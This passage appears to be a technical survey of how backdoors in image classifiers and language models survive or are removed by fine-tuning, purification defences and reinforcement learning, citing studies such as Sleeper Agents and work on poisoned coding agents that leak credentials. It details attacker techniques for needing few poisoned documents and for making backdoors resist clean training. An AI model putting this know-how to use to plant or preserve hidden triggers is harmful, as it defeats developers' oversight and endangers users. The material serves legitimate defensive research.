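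### Models fine-tuned from the same weights

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained image network on photographs, clipart, quick drawings or chest X-rays. When they fine-tuned it twice on the same task, performance did not drop along the straight line between the two resulting sets of weights. It did drop between two networks trained from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights.

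On clipart, the two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart, while two networks trained from random weights were 822 apart, a ratio of 4.6. The ratio was similar for photographs and drawings but only 1.3 for X-rays. None of these models had a backdoor, so the results support the suspicion that the poison explains little of the distance of 44 between Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' clean model and the backdoored model they trained from scratch.

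Each network fine-tuned on clipart ended at a distance of about 157 from the ImageNet weights. If the two runs had moved in perpendicular directions, the networks would have ended 222 apart. They ended closer than that, so the runs must have moved partly in the same direction.

A clean model and a backdoored one fine-tuned from it also share starting weights, so one would expect clean loss to stay low along the straight line between them, as the basin plots of Zhang, Lyu and colleagues suggest. This expectation is less reliable for text models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same weights can end in any of a small set of basins, and that models in different basins can generalize differently to unfamiliar data.

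### A path between two backdoored models

In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) asked whether a defender with two backdoored models and a few clean images could find a harmless model between them. They independently trained two networks on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images had a white block in the corner. Then they used only clean images to fit a Bézier curve between the two networks.

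For each network, the table compares a point near the start of the curve with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. The point is t = 0.1 for VGG (a standard image network) on CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 for a ResNet on house numbers (SVHN).

| Network | Clean images | Clean accuracy, path | ASR, path | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning | ASR, fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
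| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 50 | 82% | 16% | 76% | 60% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and the path both removed the backdoor, but the path preserved more clean accuracy. On SVHN, the path removed a backdoor that fine-tuning often left in place. Networks away from the ends of the path classified triggered images about as accurately as clean ones.

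The point at t = 0.1, where the backdoor fails, may be far from the first backdoored model in weight space. Its weights are 81% those of the first model, 18% those of the bend and 1% those of the second model, and independently trained models are far apart. If the two models were 44 apart and the bend lay halfway between them, this point would be 4.4 from the first model, twice as far as fine-tuning moved the weights when Zhang, Lyu and colleagues installed a backdoor. The path was also fitted using only clean images, so nothing in the fitting kept the trigger working.

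Distance alone didn't remove the backdoor. As a control, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the first VGG model, scaled so that it typically moved the weights as far as the distance between the two models. Clean accuracy fell to 21%, but the ASR stayed at 97%. That ASR is hard to interpret, because a damaged network that assigns most images to the attacker's class would have an equally high ASR.

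They also considered an attacker who expects this defence. The attacker fitted a path between the two models on poisoned data, adjusting the two models as well, until the backdoor worked at least 95% of the time everywhere along it. When the defender then fitted a new path between the adjusted models on clean images, most of the models between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 were free of the backdoor.

The attacker's path is also relevant to the escape-time argument. The path was fitted to the mixed loss, and if that loss stayed low along its whole length, there was almost no barrier between the two backdoored minima, so weights could drift from one to the other while the trigger kept working.

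### Purified models that relearn the backdoor

A low ASR after a defence doesn't show how far the backdoor is from returning. Min, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) by briefly retraining purified models on data with a few poisoned images. In their main experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned, purified them, and then retrained them for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which had the trigger.

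They chose the number of poisoned images for each trigger so that a model with no previous backdoor would barely learn one. The table gives the ASR before and after retraining for three triggers: a patch (five poisoned images), a pattern blended into the whole image (one) and a faint pattern that differs from image to image (ten).

| Model | Patch | Blended | Image-specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
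| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% |
| Pruning | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% |
| Reconstructed trigger | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% |
| Path-aware minimization | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% |

A poisoning ratio of about 0.001, or one blended image in 1,000, brought back most of the backdoor in models purified by FT-SAM, the defence based on sharpness-aware minimization. Models purified by exact purification, which fine-tunes on images with the real trigger and their true labels, resisted relearning the backdoor almost as well as a model that had never had one. A defender normally can't use this method because the trigger is unknown.

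To explain the difference, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line from each purified model's weights back to those of the original backdoored model. For the ordinary defences, the ASR had risen above 20% by somewhat more than halfway to the backdoored model. For exact purification, it stayed at 2% or lower until more than 80% of the way. They concluded that ordinary defences stop too close to the backdoored weights.

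They also concluded that backdoored and purified models lie in separate basins, with a barrier between them. This second conclusion is weaker because they measured the error on triggered images, which has to rise from near 0% to near 100% between a model with a backdoor and one without. This can happen inside a single valley of the clean loss. The error stayed high along the lines between exact purification and the other defences, which means the trigger failed at every point.

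The lines may differ in length, so the fraction of a line over which a model stays harmless doesn't measure distance. A model could stay harmless over most of the line simply because it gives triggered images their true labels by a wide margin, and so keeps doing so for longer as its weights move back towards the backdoored ones.

The defence that Min and colleagues built on this idea, path-aware minimization, gives better evidence. It resembles sharpness-aware minimization, but the temporary step goes towards the backdoored weights θ*. From the current weights θ, each update moves to

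θ + ρ (θ* − θ) / ‖θ* − θ‖

and computes the gradient there, then applies it to θ. The step has length ρ. At the temporary point the backdoor is stronger, so training on triggered images with true labels still produces a sizeable gradient after the backdoor has stopped working at θ. The method uses reconstructed triggers, the same kind as in the fourth row of the table. Training on those images in the ordinary way left a model that relearned the patch completely, while path-aware minimization kept the ASR below 4%.

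Larger values of ρ made relearning harder and reduced clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR after relearning was 7.5%, and purification lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The backdoored Tiny ImageNet models came from fine-tuning an ImageNet network at a learning rate of 0.001, so the approach isn't limited to backdoors trained from scratch.

### Leaving the region by reordering neurons

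A defender usually has only one backdoored model. Zhao and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a copy on clean data and fitting a path between the original and the copy. In their example, fine-tuning had already removed the backdoor from the copy. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the backdoor remained. With an image-specific trigger, the backdoored model and its slightly fine-tuned copy lay in the same region of low backdoor loss, and the fitted curve between them stayed there too.

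Their solution uses the fact that the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but can move the weights a long way. The defence has two stages:

1. It reorders the neurons of a copy so that their responses to clean images differ as much as possible from those of the neurons in the same positions in the original. It fits a curve between the original and the copy on clean data and takes the model at t = 0.4.
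2. It reorders that model's neurons to match the original again, fits a second curve between the two, and again takes the model at t = 0.4.

Halfway along a straight line between the original model and its reordered copy, each neuron is an average of two unrelated ones, which normally ruins both the model's ordinary function and the backdoor. Fitting the curve on clean data then partly repairs the ordinary function but not the backdoor, so the second stage recovers more of the clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues ran three rounds, with a little fine-tuning between them, using 5% of the clean training data.

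The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. The last row shows the attack by Pham, Ta and colleagues that trains the backdoor into a flat region of the loss landscape.

| Trigger | No defence | Path to fine-tuned copy | FT-SAM | Reordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 88.7% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Blended | 99.6% | 99.0% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Image-specific | 94.9% | 92.1% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
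| Patch, flat region | 93.5% | 91.8% | 60.0% | 1.1% |

Reordering worked even on the backdoor in a flat region, but it lowers clean accuracy more than FT-SAM does. The drop was about 3.5 percentage points for the three ordinary backdoors on CIFAR-10, and eight or nine points for a blended trigger on 100 ImageNet classes.

Peng and colleagues also prove that reordering the neurons in this way raises an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. The loss itself may not rise, however, and the same result applies to clean data, so the theorem can't explain why the backdoor weakens more than ordinary accuracy does. The more likely reason is that the fitting uses only clean images.

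### Moving away from the backdoored weights

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* starts from the line through the backdoored weights θ* and the weights θ_ft that ordinary fine-tuning reaches:

θ(t) = θ* + t (θ_ft − θ*)

The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet-18 on all the available clean data for each of four backdoors, then followed the line from the backdoored weights (t = 0) through the fine-tuned weights (t = 1) to t = 2. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell and the backdoor loss stayed low, except for a patch trigger. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the backdoor loss rose steeply and the ASR dropped, with little change in the clean loss, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

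That isn't true of every fine-tuning run. One of the same four backdoors uses a trigger that varies with the input, and in the paper's main experiments on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on only 5% of the clean data cut its ASR from 98% to 1.7%. How the model is fine-tuned evidently matters as much as the kind of backdoor.

The defence, D3, maximizes the distance from the backdoored weights while keeping the clean loss below a limit ε. In practice it minimizes

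−d(θ, θ*) + λ · max(0, L_c(θ) − ε)

with ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label. Below the limit, the clean loss has no influence and the weights simply move away. Above it, the penalty pulls them back.

The distance d covers only the network's linear layers, which in a ResNet-18 means the final layer. The researchers restricted it because pushing all the weights away would overfit the network to the few clean images. They also held the overall size of the linear layers' weights fixed, since otherwise training could increase the distance by scaling them up without changing the network's predictions. The distance in D3 is therefore quite different from the whole-network distances of 2 and 44 measured by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues.

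The first two columns of results are averages over seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. The last two show the ASR when attackers used sharpness-aware minimization, at the strongest setting tested, to place the backdoor in a flat region.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR, flat patch | ASR, flat blended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.0% | 96.9% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
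| Fine-tuning | 92.1% | 38.9% | 71.2% | 82.2% |
| FT-SAM | 92.5% | 3.9% | 54.8% | 91.9% |
| D3 | 91.9% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

D3 did best by a wide margin when the attacker had flattened the region. It also worked with only 1% of the clean data, leaving a patch trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.3% and the model with a clean accuracy of 88.6%. It worked with 2,500 artificially generated images as well. When half of the training data was poisoned, the ASR stayed at about 2% or lower, though clean accuracy dropped to between 87% and 89%.

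Varying the settings gives some evidence that the outward push is what removes the backdoor. Raising λ from 10 to 40, which gives the clean loss more weight relative to distance, raised the ASR of a blended trigger from 0.2% to 23.4%. Loosening the clean-loss limit from 0 to 0.5 lowered the average ASR over three backdoors from 0.8% to 0.2% and reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

These figures were measured immediately after the defence, so they don't show whether a few poisoned images would bring the backdoor back. FST, another fine-tuning defence, also held up fairly well against the flattened backdoors, with an ASR of 4.0% for the patch and 12.6% for the blended trigger. But when Min and colleagues retrained models purified with FST, five poisoned images completely restored an ordinary patch backdoor.

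### Is the starting point a minimum of the backdoor loss?

To explain the rise beyond t = 1, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* assumes that the backdoored weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss. With v = θ_ft − θ* and H_b the Hessian of the backdoor loss at θ*, the second-order approximation is then

L_b(θ(t)) − L_b(θ*) ≈ ½ t² vᵀ H_b v

so the backdoor loss should grow with the square of t.

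The backdoor loss isn't exactly flat at θ*, because θ* is a minimum of the mixed loss. But this strengthens the argument, because if the backdoor loss still has a slope there, a gradient step on the clean loss also raises the backdoor loss to first order.

A more serious gap is that a minimum can have zero curvature in some directions. If v lies in one of them, the formula predicts no rise in loss. The loss grows in every direction only if the minimum is strict, with positive curvature in all of them. Large networks rarely have such minima. Weights that affect neither clean nor triggered images give flat directions, and so do changes of scale that leave the network's function unchanged.

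Quadratic growth also fits the measurements poorly, because the measured backdoor loss stayed low up to t = 1 and then rose steeply. A quadratic that starts near zero and reaches 2 at t = 2 would be at 0.5 at t = 1, where the probability of the attacker's label would be only 61%.

The shape of the classification loss explains this pattern better. Suppose that on triggered images the attacker's class scores 10 points higher than the next-highest class at t = 0, and that this lead shrinks by 6 for each unit of t. For those two classes alone, the loss is log(1 + e^(−lead)).

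| t | Lead of the attacker's class | Backdoor loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −2 | 2.1 |

The lead falls at a constant rate, but the loss looks flat at first and then climbs. On this account, nothing traps the weights in the backdoor region. Clean fine-tuning follows only the clean loss, so a barrier in the backdoor loss couldn't stop it. It stops when the clean loss has little slope left or the training budget runs out. By then, it may have removed more than half of the backdoor's lead without visibly changing the ASR. Plotting the lead, rather than the loss, along the line would test this.

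### One basin or two?

The findings about basins mostly agree once one separates the models, their starting points and the loss that each study followed.

| Study | Models compared | Shared start? | What happens between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Two clean models fine-tuned on the same task | Yes | Clean accuracy holds on a line |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two backdoored models trained independently | No | Clean accuracy holds on a fitted curve, but the backdoor fails |
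| Min and colleagues | A backdoored model and its purified version | Yes | The backdoor fails part of the way along a line |
| Peng and colleagues | A backdoored model and its fine-tuned copy | Yes | Clean and backdoor loss both stay low on a fitted curve |
| *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* | A backdoored model and its fine-tuned version | Yes | Backdoor loss stays low on a line for three of four triggers |

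A purified model usually begins as a copy of the backdoored one, so the 2020 result suggests that the two share a basin of the clean loss. The trigger works in one part of that basin and fails in another. Min and colleagues' separate basins are probably these two parts, and the other studies' shared region is the part where the trigger still works. Confirming this would require measuring the clean loss along Min and colleagues' lines. A barrier there would mean that some defences push the weights into a different basin.

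The advice to move far from the backdoored weights is also consistent with the finding that backdoors close to the clean weights are hard to remove, because the two concern different distances. The shift δ runs from the clean weights θ to the backdoored weights θ*, while the defences measure how far the weights have moved from θ*. If δ has length 2.1 and a defence moves the weights by 10, they end between 7.9 and 12.1 from θ. This is farther from the clean model than the backdoored model was, even if the defence permanently removes the backdoor.

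In the same example, a move of only 2.1 in exactly the right direction would restore the original clean model. That model never had a backdoor, so it should resist relearning about as well as the never-backdoored one in Min and colleagues' tests. Lasting removal therefore doesn't require a long move away from θ*, but a long move helps a defender who doesn't know the direction of δ, because moving farther in any direction is more likely to leave the region where the trigger works.

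## Persistence in large language models

Developers often build on a language model that someone else trained. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers. Many then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training raises the probability of those that score well. A backdoor in the original model has to survive both stages to be useful to the attacker. Both stages also differ from the image experiments in ways that matter for the location account, the idea that a backdoor's place in weight space determines how long it lasts.

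Developers train nearly all language models with Adam or AdamW, which move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. With seven billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00005, a single update can move the model a distance of about 4. The image classifier of Zhang, Lyu and colleagues moved 2.1 in 20,000 steps of poisoned fine-tuning. Distances in models of such different sizes can be compared only as fractions of the length of the whole weight vector.

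Many developers also train only an adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, this means 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Matrices without an adapter don't change. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL with LoRA didn't change the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words at its input. If a backdoor depended on the embedding of a rare word, such training could counter the backdoor only by changing other weights.

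Fine-tuning a language model also takes fewer passes through the data, often between one and five, while Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' longer fine-tuning runs went through the image dataset about 50 times. The loss on text stays well above zero because nobody can predict the next word with certainty, so gradients and their noise don't fade as they do in a classifier that fits every image. Poisoned training may therefore stop long before the weights reach a minimum of the mixed loss.

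Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes the training objective. If the trigger never appears during RL, the model never shows the backdoor behaviour and is never rewarded or penalised for it, so RL can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes.

### How much poison a language model needs

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the backdoor failed with 100.

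The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million. The same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

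This seems to conflict with the shift formula, in which a backdoor needs a certain ratio of poisoned to clean examples, because that formula describes a minimum, where the push from the poisoned examples balances the pull from the clean ones. Training may end before the two balance. Under plain SGD, clean training multiplies a shift along a direction of curvature h by e^(−hT), where T is the sum of the learning rates. If hT is much smaller than 1, clean examples undo almost none of the shift, so it is roughly the sum of the pushes from all the poisoned examples and depends on their number rather than on the amount of clean data.

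The location account would therefore predict a constant number of poisoned examples for a backdoor in very flat directions of the clean loss. Souly and colleagues didn't measure curvature, so this remains an inference. Larger models may also learn more from each example, but that can't explain why the number stayed nearly constant when only the amount of clean data changed.

In experiments that needed less compute, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its pretraining and installed the language-switching backdoor. They inserted poisoned batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step, and poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in each. The spacing of these batches made little difference for a given total number of poisoned samples. When a larger share of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total.

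Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. This may be because Adam rescales the updates, so one of their 1,024-sample batches with 512 poisoned samples won't push the weights five times as far as one with 102.

Lower learning rates required more poisoned examples. With 1,000 training examples and single-example batches, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed an attack success rate of 80% at the highest learning rate, and 90 at a rate sixteen times lower. If each poisoned example shifted the weights by the same amount, in proportion to the learning rate, the lower rate would have required 320. Adding up equal shifts therefore only roughly predicts the number needed, at least for the optimizer and fine-tuning method used here, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

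The order of the data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples could install a backdoor in the Llama model at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after thousands of harmless ones. A late attack needed fewer poisoned examples when less harmless training came before it. Souly and colleagues are not sure why, but they suspect that the harmless training moved the weights to a point where the backdoor was harder to learn. If so, the distance to a backdoored minimum depends on which clean weights the attacker starts from, even among weights that behave similarly.

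### Forgetting during further training

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the Pythia model near the end of its pretraining, with five fully poisoned batches, and then completed the original schedule with clean data. The ASR fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. This could happen if the shift in the weights is spread over directions whose curvatures differ by factors of ten, because each tenfold increase in training would then remove about one more portion of it. A shift along a single direction would shrink exponentially. The ASR isn't proportional to the shift, so the shape of the curve is only weak evidence that the shift is spread out this way.

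Another of their results supports the same conclusion. Among models poisoned with different mixtures of data, one lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 clean steps, so no single number can describe how persistent such backdoors are. A shift partly in steep directions and partly in very flat ones would produce an early drop in ASR followed by a long tail.

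Clean training sometimes brought the ASR close to zero, as it did when all the poisoned examples came at the start of the Llama model's fine-tuning and about 100,000 clean examples followed. Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the models to answer German questions in English. For the poisoned Pythia model, 250 steps on 2,000 such examples reduced the ASR almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples reduced it considerably, and 100 brought it below 30%.

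These examples contradict the backdoor behaviour, so their gradients probably oppose the backdoor far more directly than those of ordinary text. A defender would need to know the behaviour but not the trigger. The experiment also doesn't show whether a little more poison would bring the backdoor back, as it did in many purified image classifiers.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that safety training can leave backdoors in place. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one of which inserted vulnerabilities into code. In Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden text before answering. SFT was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models. Zhan and colleagues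 report that the code backdoor stayed active under RL and became slightly stronger in one configuration, though the increase may have been noise.

### Software agents after supervised and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the backdoors in their three software-engineering agents, all Qwen models, lasted through further training. The trigger was a comment in text that the agent read, and it made the agent issue a command that leaked credentials. After installing the backdoor, they ran 3,000 clean SFT updates on records of 5,000 successful tasks, then 150 RL steps with a reward for fixing software issues. The table gives the ASR on 100 test cases with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work.

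| Model size | After installation | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL left the rest almost unchanged. When the trigger came at the first possible position, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during RL, but each percentage point is a single test case, so the rise could easily be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. RL may therefore sometimes strengthen a backdoor, but the cause is unknown.

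Small steps alone could explain why RL had so little effect. The learning rate was 0.00005 in SFT and at most 0.0000005 in RL. With Adam-type steps, the SFT updates could move a weight by up to about 0.15 in total, and the RL updates by about 0.000075, or 2,000 times less. The experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would also survive RL that moved the weights as far as SFT did.

The results of continued SFT are more informative about where the weights settle. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. When training resumed from a model saved near the end of that run, 800 more updates on those records left the ASR at 16%, but 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records reduced it to 2%.

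By the time of that split, training had gone through the original records almost ten times. The model probably fitted them closely, so their gradients would have been small. If so, the weights had settled near a minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor still partly worked, and the new data, which had a somewhat different loss, moved them away from it. Other explanations are possible, because the new records came from failed attempts at tasks and that branch ran for longer.

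Survival also depended heavily on details of the data. In the earlier version of the experiment, the datasets for installing the backdoor, clean SFT and testing had only a handful of complete records in common, though other records may have come from the same tasks. With this overlap, the same SFT procedure left the 3-billion-parameter model with an ASR of 49% instead of 8%, and the 7-billion-parameter model with 40% instead of 20%. These differences are larger than any in the table, so the table can't show how survival depends on model size.

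Installing the backdoor also cut the share of benchmark tasks that the largest model solved from 34% to 7%. The image classifiers of Zhang, Lyu and colleagues kept almost all their accuracy. A backdoored minimum close to the clean weights should barely affect ordinary behaviour, so the language model may not have reached one.

Zhan and colleagues predict a backdoor's survival from its initial strength and the agreement between the clean and backdoor gradients, a quantity that also appears in the one-step formula. To vary these two predictors, they trained two LoRA adapters for the same backdoored model. One lowered the backdoor loss, and the other increased the agreement while a penalty kept the backdoor loss near its original value. Adding the adapters in different proportions produced models with backdoor losses from about 0.1 down to 0.0000001 and agreement from −0.50 to 0.78.

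Each of these variants went through at least two SFT runs on the earlier data. Backdoors survived better on that data, so the high survival rates among the strongest variants may not carry over to the stricter setup. In a separate check, replacing the agreement adapter with a random one of the same rank hardly changed the agreement. Whether clean training reinforces or erodes a backdoor evidently depends on movement in particular directions, which a small random change to the weights is unlikely to match. An attacker can raise both strength and agreement before releasing the model, and doing so increased the backdoor's survival at all three sizes.

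### Protecting old skills can protect the backdoor

Fine-tuning on new tasks often makes a model worse at old ones. Developers counter this by mixing old training examples into the new data, which is called replay, or by freezing some of the weights. Cui and colleagues tested how these methods affect a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They had chosen the trigger so that the clean and backdoor gradients were aligned. They trained the model for a round on clean reviews, then fine-tuned it on programming and mathematics.

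| Fine-tuning method | ASR | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Both methods preserved the backdoor along with the old skill, probably for different reasons. Replay adds gradients from clean reviews, which for this trigger should also reinforce the backdoor. Freezing limits how the weights can move, and the poor result on programming suggests that this model changed too little to learn the new task.

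Replay doesn't protect every backdoor. Cui and colleagues also tried a trigger chosen only to make the backdoor easy to learn. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this backdoor still had an ASR of 91% after the round of fine-tuning on clean reviews. Fine-tuning on the new tasks then reduced the ASR to 15%, even though replay preserved the model's ability to classify reviews.

Cui and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For an ordinary trigger, training on clean reviews cut the ASR from 100% to 70%, even though the cosine was 0.20. For the optimized trigger, the cosine was 0.60 and the ASR stayed at 100%. By the one-step formula, a small clean step should strengthen the backdoor whenever the cosine is positive. But the formula requires gradients with respect to the weights, and Cui and colleagues used gradients with respect to the model's last-layer representation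 of the text, which can give a cosine of the opposite sign.

### How far each stage moves the weights

None of these backdoor studies measured how far the weights moved, the curvature around them or the height of a barrier. Zhan and colleagues and Cui and colleagues measured gradients, and Souly and colleagues measured only behaviour. Cui and colleagues' theoretical bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning depends on the length of the weight change, but they gave no value for that length.

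Measurements of ordinary training fill part of the gap. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared publicly released models with the checkpoints they were trained from. The table gives the length of the weight change as a percentage of the length of the starting weights. The last column gives the curvature along that change, relative to the average over random directions.

| Training stage | Weight change | Relative curvature |
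| --- | --- | --- |
| Stretches of late pretraining, 7 billion parameters | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT, 7 billion parameters | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL directly after pretraining, 7 billion parameters | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| RL after other fine-tuning, 1 billion parameters | 0.05% | 563 |

In these models, RL moved the weights at least 100 times less than SFT did. RL can also leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) replaced 1% to 10% of the words in the original model's answers to mathematics problems with the RL model's choices, and this was often enough to recover most of the improvement from RL. Most of the words that RL promoted already had a reasonable probability in the original model.

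Garg, Kumar and colleagues installed a nearly perfect backdoor in an image network by changing its weights by about 5%, and in a small text network by changing them by about 0.5%. An SFT stage that changes the weights by 15% moves them much further than either of these shifts, but the RL stages move them less than both. If backdoors in large language models require shifts of similar relative size, RL is unlikely to move the weights out of the region where the trigger works, unless it happens to move them in just the direction that disables the backdoor. This fits the results for software agents and the report in *Sleeper Agents* that SFT was the more effective countermeasure. However, the SFT stages in the table were large, and a smaller one of 3,000 updates on 5,000 records may change the weights by much less than 15%.

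The amount of change also depends on the training method. In *What Broke & Why*, full-weight RL moved the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model about seven times as far as RL with LoRA moved those of a 32-billion-parameter model. The full-weight run was also twice as long, so LoRA may account for only part of the difference. No weight in either run changed by more than 1% of the typical spread of the weights in its matrix.

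### How many weights change

Some researchers count changed weights instead of measuring distance. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL typically leaves at least 70% of a model's weights unchanged, while SFT often leaves only 5% to 15% unchanged. A backdoor might therefore survive RL because the weights that hold it don't change, but these figures alone don't establish that.

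Rounding makes that conclusion unreliable, because many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Shiromani repeated a released model's preference training (fine-tuning on comparisons of better and worse answers) while keeping the weights at higher precision. After the result was rounded to bfloat16, 48% of the weights were identical to their starting values, the same share as in the released model. Many of these weights had probably changed by too little for bfloat16 to record.

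If the optimizer doesn't keep a more precise copy of the weights, small updates are also lost to rounding during training. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, 99% of the weights never changed at a learning rate of 0.0000005, compared with 36% to 46% at 0.00005. Zhan and colleagues used the same two rates for RL and SFT. Rounding could therefore preserve a backdoor at a low learning rate even if the gradients opposed it, and its survival would not be evidence about the loss landscape.

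### Curvature along the update

For the last column of the table on weight changes, Shiromani used the Fisher matrix, which is often close to the Hessian, to calculate how much a small move along each update changes the model's word probabilities on ordinary text. A value of 563 means that the move changes the probabilities 563 times as much as an average random move of the same length.

SFT and RL therefore move the weights in unusually sharp directions, which makes sense because both are meant to change how the model responds to ordinary text. RL's short updates have much more effect for their length than SFT's, but SFT's total effect, estimated as relative curvature times squared distance, is still more than 100 times as large. This comparison is rough because a quadratic approximation may fail over a move of 15%.

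The value near 1 for late pretraining supports the escape formula's assumption that SGD noise follows the curvature. Under that assumption, the weights jitter equally far in every direction, so the difference between two distant checkpoints should look random, as it did on ordinary prose. The agreement is incomplete, because some differences had a relative curvature of up to 25 on mathematics and code, and the distance grew more slowly with training time than the simplest version of the theory predicts. The result also does not give a barrier height for a backdoored minimum.

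The same calculation could test the location account directly in a language model. If a backdoor's shift lies in flat directions of the clean loss, its relative curvature should be low on clean text and high on text with the trigger. Ordinary SFT updates would then be nearly perpendicular to the shift and erode it slowly. If the shift also had high curvature on clean text, flatness could not explain why the backdoor survived, and low backdoor loss or small training steps would be more likely reasons.
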